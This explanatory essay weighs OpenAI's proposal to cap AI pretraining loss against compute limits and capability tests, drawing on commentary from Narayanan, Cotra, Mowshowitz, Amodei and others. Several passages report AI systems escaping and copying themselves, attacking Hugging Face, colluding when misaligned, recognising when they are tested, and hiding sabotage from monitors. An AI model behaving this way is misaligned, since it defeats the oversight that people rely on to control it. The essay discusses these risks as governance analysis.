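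Narayanan argues for resilience in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI. He would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and prepare for that. He thinks attempts to stop dangerous models from spreading at all may work until they suddenly fail, leaving people to face a very strong model without having dealt with weaker ones. If weaker models spread first, defences can improve along with them. To defend against biological attacks, he would rather screen the materials an attacker needs than stop AI development, because screening works even if nobody foresaw the model's abilities.

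Cotra doubts that people will get enough warning. AI companies might use their systems mainly for research on better AI, so the rest of the world would see little change until the systems are very strong. Caution among customers and regulators slows useful applications but not criminal ones. Misaligned systems might also cooperate, in which case defenders could not rely on some AI systems to keep others in check.

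The incidents of 2026 count against the idea that slow adoption provides enough protection, because the models were able to attack Hugging Face without anyone outside OpenAI adopting them. But the incidents support Narayanan's other advice. OpenAI had relied too much on isolating its models, and it has since added several layers of protection in case one fails.

Narayanan also said what would change his mind, including evidence that attackers gain on defenders in cybersecurity as models improve. The evidence so far is mixed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had patched very few of the flaws the model had found. But the company's limited release let defenders start on repairs before attackers had the same tool. Anthropic could give them this head start because it had tested the model and held it back, so in this case resilience depended on finding the ability early.

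## OpenAI's proposal to set limits by prediction loss

A developer can test for an ability only after someone has thought of it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, suggests a limit that would work without a list of abilities. In it, Jakub Pachocki asks developers to agree on a level of pretraining loss and not to go below it until they have better ways of monitoring their models. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although large AI companies usually keep such figures secret.

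### OpenAI's loss figures

A model's loss depends on the text it has to predict, and OpenAI measures loss on its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of the training data. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He explains that it is less suitable for older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

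He gives the results as log-perplexities. The table converts them to perplexity, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | productive use of chain of thought |
| below 0.80 | below 2.23 | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
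| about 0.76 | 2.14 | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | further transformative abilities, not yet known |

These losses are averages per token, so small differences compound over a passage. Lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the right token from 37 to 47 percent. Over 100 tokens, the better model assigns the correct text a probability about ten billion times as high.

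### Why Pachocki wants to limit the loss

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it can use short codes for the tokens it expects. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, a million tokens of OpenAI's code would take up about 1.43 million bits, and at 0.76 they would take up about 1.10 million, not counting the model itself. He attributes most new abilities to progress on this one task. GPT-4, for example, could already make good use of chain of thought, which led researchers to train reasoning models.

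Loss also remains usable when other tests stop being informative. By GPT-4, models had nearly mastered the benchmarks of GPT-3's time, and GPT-2 would have failed almost everything on a modern benchmark. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them, so he would set the limit on the loss itself.

Developers can often forecast a model's loss from the losses of smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could cancel a training run they expected to cross the limit. This is an advantage over capability tests, which require a model that already exists.

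Developers could go past the limit once monitoring reached an agreed milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki expects today's alignment checks to work less well as the loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested or trained. A new monitoring method would therefore have to work on a model close to the limit, since success with an older model would be weak evidence.

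He is in a hurry because AI may soon speed up pretraining research. Mathematical results came suddenly at OpenAI. He thinks discoveries about pretraining could come just as suddenly, as soon as 2027, because researchers in that field have often missed simple ideas for years. Better models would then find ways to train still better ones, and he doubts monitoring would improve as fast.

OpenAI's plot shows a steep acceleration in 2026, but the acceleration is not yet evidence of such a loop. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, as he partly acknowledges. A computer can check a formal proof without training a model, but testing an idea about pretraining requires experiments, and an idea that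 works in a small model may fail in a large one.

### Similar losses, different abilities

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the values on the plot. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the loss fell a long way by GPT-6.2 and further in an unreleased model. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

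If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's loss, the limit might have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, which was far more capable. Over roughly the same period, the METR time horizon of OpenAI's best model grew from minutes to hours, and a loss limit would have done little to slow that progress.

Pachocki could reply that GPT-4's base model already had much of this potential, and that OpenAI learned only later how to bring it out. If so, the loss indicates what a model could eventually do with better post-training. Developers would then need to guess how much better post-training will get, and set the limit well before the point that worries them.

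OpenAI could test this by giving GPT-4's base model the same post-training as GPT-5.2. If the resulting model were nearly as capable as GPT-5.2, the base model already had the potential in 2023. Giving identical post-training to base models with different losses would also address Mowshowitz's other main objection, that lower loss and better mathematics may have arrived together only because everything was improving. OpenAI's newer models also had different data and more training of other kinds, and a plot of loss over time cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of lower loss.

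### Whether two losses are comparable

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so loss per token can differ even between models that predict equally well. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same 1,000-character text. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the second's splits it into 200 longer tokens, its loss per token is 1.00. This difference is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

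Dividing by the amount of text solves this problem. If each character takes up one byte, both models have a loss of about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies may need to report this measure. Mowshowitz also worries that OpenAI's plot may not correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, and if this makes its tokens longer, the newer models would look worse than they are, which could explain some of the similarity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

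According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord has a different worry, that the plot's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small test set may contain too many programs of a kind that recent models happen to know well. Outsiders cannot check this without the code.

Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison between companies. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its new base model on OpenAI's code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, or a perplexity of 2.27. Suleyman says this result is directly comparable with OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokenizer, and that it roughly matches the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and has a licence to use its models until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para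 treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). A competitor without such ties might not get access to OpenAI's code, and would have reason to distrust a test that its rival chose.

Microsoft's figure also suggests that some of the cybersecurity abilities Pachocki associates with losses below 0.8 may have appeared above that level. If the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol had a loss of about 0.82, the loss of the earlier GPT-5.5 was probably no lower, yet GPT-5.5 had already taken over AISI's simulated company network.

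Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some details of a program, such as variable names, are arbitrary, and no model can predict them perfectly. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the loss that training can still remove. If it is 0.3, the same step would remove only 13 percent. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed 21 percent if the minimum is 0.6 and 12 percent if it is 0.3. The next step could be about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, or much larger. Pachocki warns that near the minimum, small improvements in loss would correspond to large gains in intelligence.

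### From loss to abilities

Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and the same applies to the next range, 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki extrapolated that range from recent progress, but he has no theory that connects these values to particular abilities. A binding limit would depend on the exact numbers, although his case for caution doesn't.

Researchers have tried to build such a theory. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains an approach that imagines a judge reading a text one token at a time to find out whether a model or a person wrote it. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, which on average equals the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the minimum:

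tokens before the judge is sure = evidence needed ÷ (loss − lowest possible loss)

If the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, it needs evidence equal to the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. A model whose loss is 0.1 above the minimum would last about 46 tokens before the judge reached those odds, and one 0.001 above it would last about 4,600, the length of a short scientific paper. Liu estimated that a model able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP, assuming that loss kept falling with compute at the known rate.

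Less than three years later, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote 722 mathematical manuscripts, although no company has spent anything close to a year's global GDP on training. The estimate may still be right for papers indistinguishable from human ones. But a paper can be useful even if a reader immediately recognises that a model wrote it, so this approach did not predict when models would start to produce new mathematics.

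PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports another objection, from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) explains that a more confident model can have lower perplexity even if it is less accurate. For example, on questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 90 percent of the time but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.55. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.85 has a lower average loss, 0.51.

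This matters less for Pachocki's purpose, because he compares generations of models on a large amount of code and doesn't claim that the loss measures the accuracy of their answers. But it does suggest a way to cheat under a common limit, since developers, who normally want a low loss, would then want to report a high one. A company could make its model less confident during the test, or train it on less of the kind of code used in the test. An evaluator could correct for the first by rescaling the model's probabilities, but the second is hard to distinguish from an honest choice of training data.

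### What the proposal leaves out

Pachocki doesn't propose a first limit or a date for one. According to Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also doesn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify that a company had reached it. The milestone matters most because it determines how long a limit lasts. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring" could mean anything from a new method that works in a few experiments to one that reliably catches sabotage by models trying to hide it.

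Sam Altman and Greg Brockman added some detail on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggest using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and think passing the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor a model. They also want to limit how much smarter than people an AI system may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. This goes beyond Pachocki's idea, since better monitoring alone would not justify removing this second limit.

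They call perplexity their closest approximation of a "model IQ". Unlike an IQ, which compares one person with others, a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code doesn't indicate how a model compares with people. A limit relative to human ability would need another measure.

A verifier would need access to the base model, a secret test set and enough knowledge of the training data to rule out cheating. Embedded evaluators could have this access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Dario Amodei's plan to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to it. Without such evaluators, outsiders have to take a company's word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains of this in Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, because nobody outside the company saw the original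 date or will see the day training begins.

### Compute and capability tests

Developers and governments could base limits on training compute or capability tests instead. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that an international authority should inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute. It also raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how fast frontier capabilities may grow each year.

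| Basis for a limit | When a developer knows the value | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before training | better algorithms and data |
| Pretraining loss | as a forecast before training, exactly afterwards | gains from post-training and tools |
| Capability tests | once there is a model to test | abilities that nobody tests or draws out |

Compute is the easiest of these to check from outside. Exame reports that Microsoft used 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days to train its new base model. If each chip performed a million billion useful operations per second, the total was about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Power use and chip purchases would help a government check such a figure, but no similar calculation would reveal the model's loss.

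But compute becomes a worse guide to ability as training gets more efficient. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, Microsoft claims that its base model got results comparable to those of DeepSeek's V4 Pro Base with between a twelfth and a quarter of the compute. If the compute needed to train an equally good model fell to a third each year, then after two years a fixed limit would allow a model that takes nine times as much compute today. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus therefore considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute, though not necessarily the right one. His colleague Ajeya Cotra calls it "a natural metric to track" and to build limits around.

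Amodei prefers capability tests. In an essay published a few hours before Altman and Brockman's, he considered a legal limit on the compute that companies use to increase capabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But he favoured a rule against training or deploying models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, with a regulator setting the thresholds. Such a rule applies directly to the capabilities people fear, and it covers post-training. However, a regulator can't set a threshold for an ability that nobody knows about, which is the weakness Pachocki wanted to avoid.

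Another of Amodei's proposals, which depends less on foreseeing abilities, would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. A government agency could extend the period. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is trying a 14-day version to give its researchers time to study each new model. Researchers could notice an unexpected ability if it shows up during the delay, but someone still has to decide which models are strong enough to require one.

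The measures would work better together. A developer could use the forecast loss to decide when a training run needs outside review, and capability tests after each stage of post-training to decide what to do with the model. An unusually low loss with ordinary test results would be a reason to keep looking for dangerous capabilities, rather than proof that the model has them. This use of loss would need less precision than a hard limit. Companies could begin by comparing each new model with their own earlier ones, as Mowshowitz suggests.

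### Responses from companies and governments

Microsoft supported OpenAI's openness about its prediction losses, but Suleyman's statement did not commit Microsoft to a limit. Anthropic had not published comparable figures. Mowshowitz urged it to do so, complaining that it preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete alternative measure. He thought securities law might explain its silence, because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and the law restricted what it could say until 14 December.

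Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's call in September for a slower pace. That was two months before OpenAI's proposal, so it doesn't count as support for a limit on loss. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese government and state media criticised Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. These objections would also apply to a limit on loss, especially one that American companies set by measuring how well models predict OpenAI's code.

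Companies that agree on a limit by themselves also risk breaking competition law. Users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have sued the companies behind them, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei has acknowledged the risk and hopes the government will grant an exemption, while Altman sees no need to wait for one. A limit on loss would be an unusually clear target for such a lawsuit, because competitors would be agreeing not to make their models better than a stated level.
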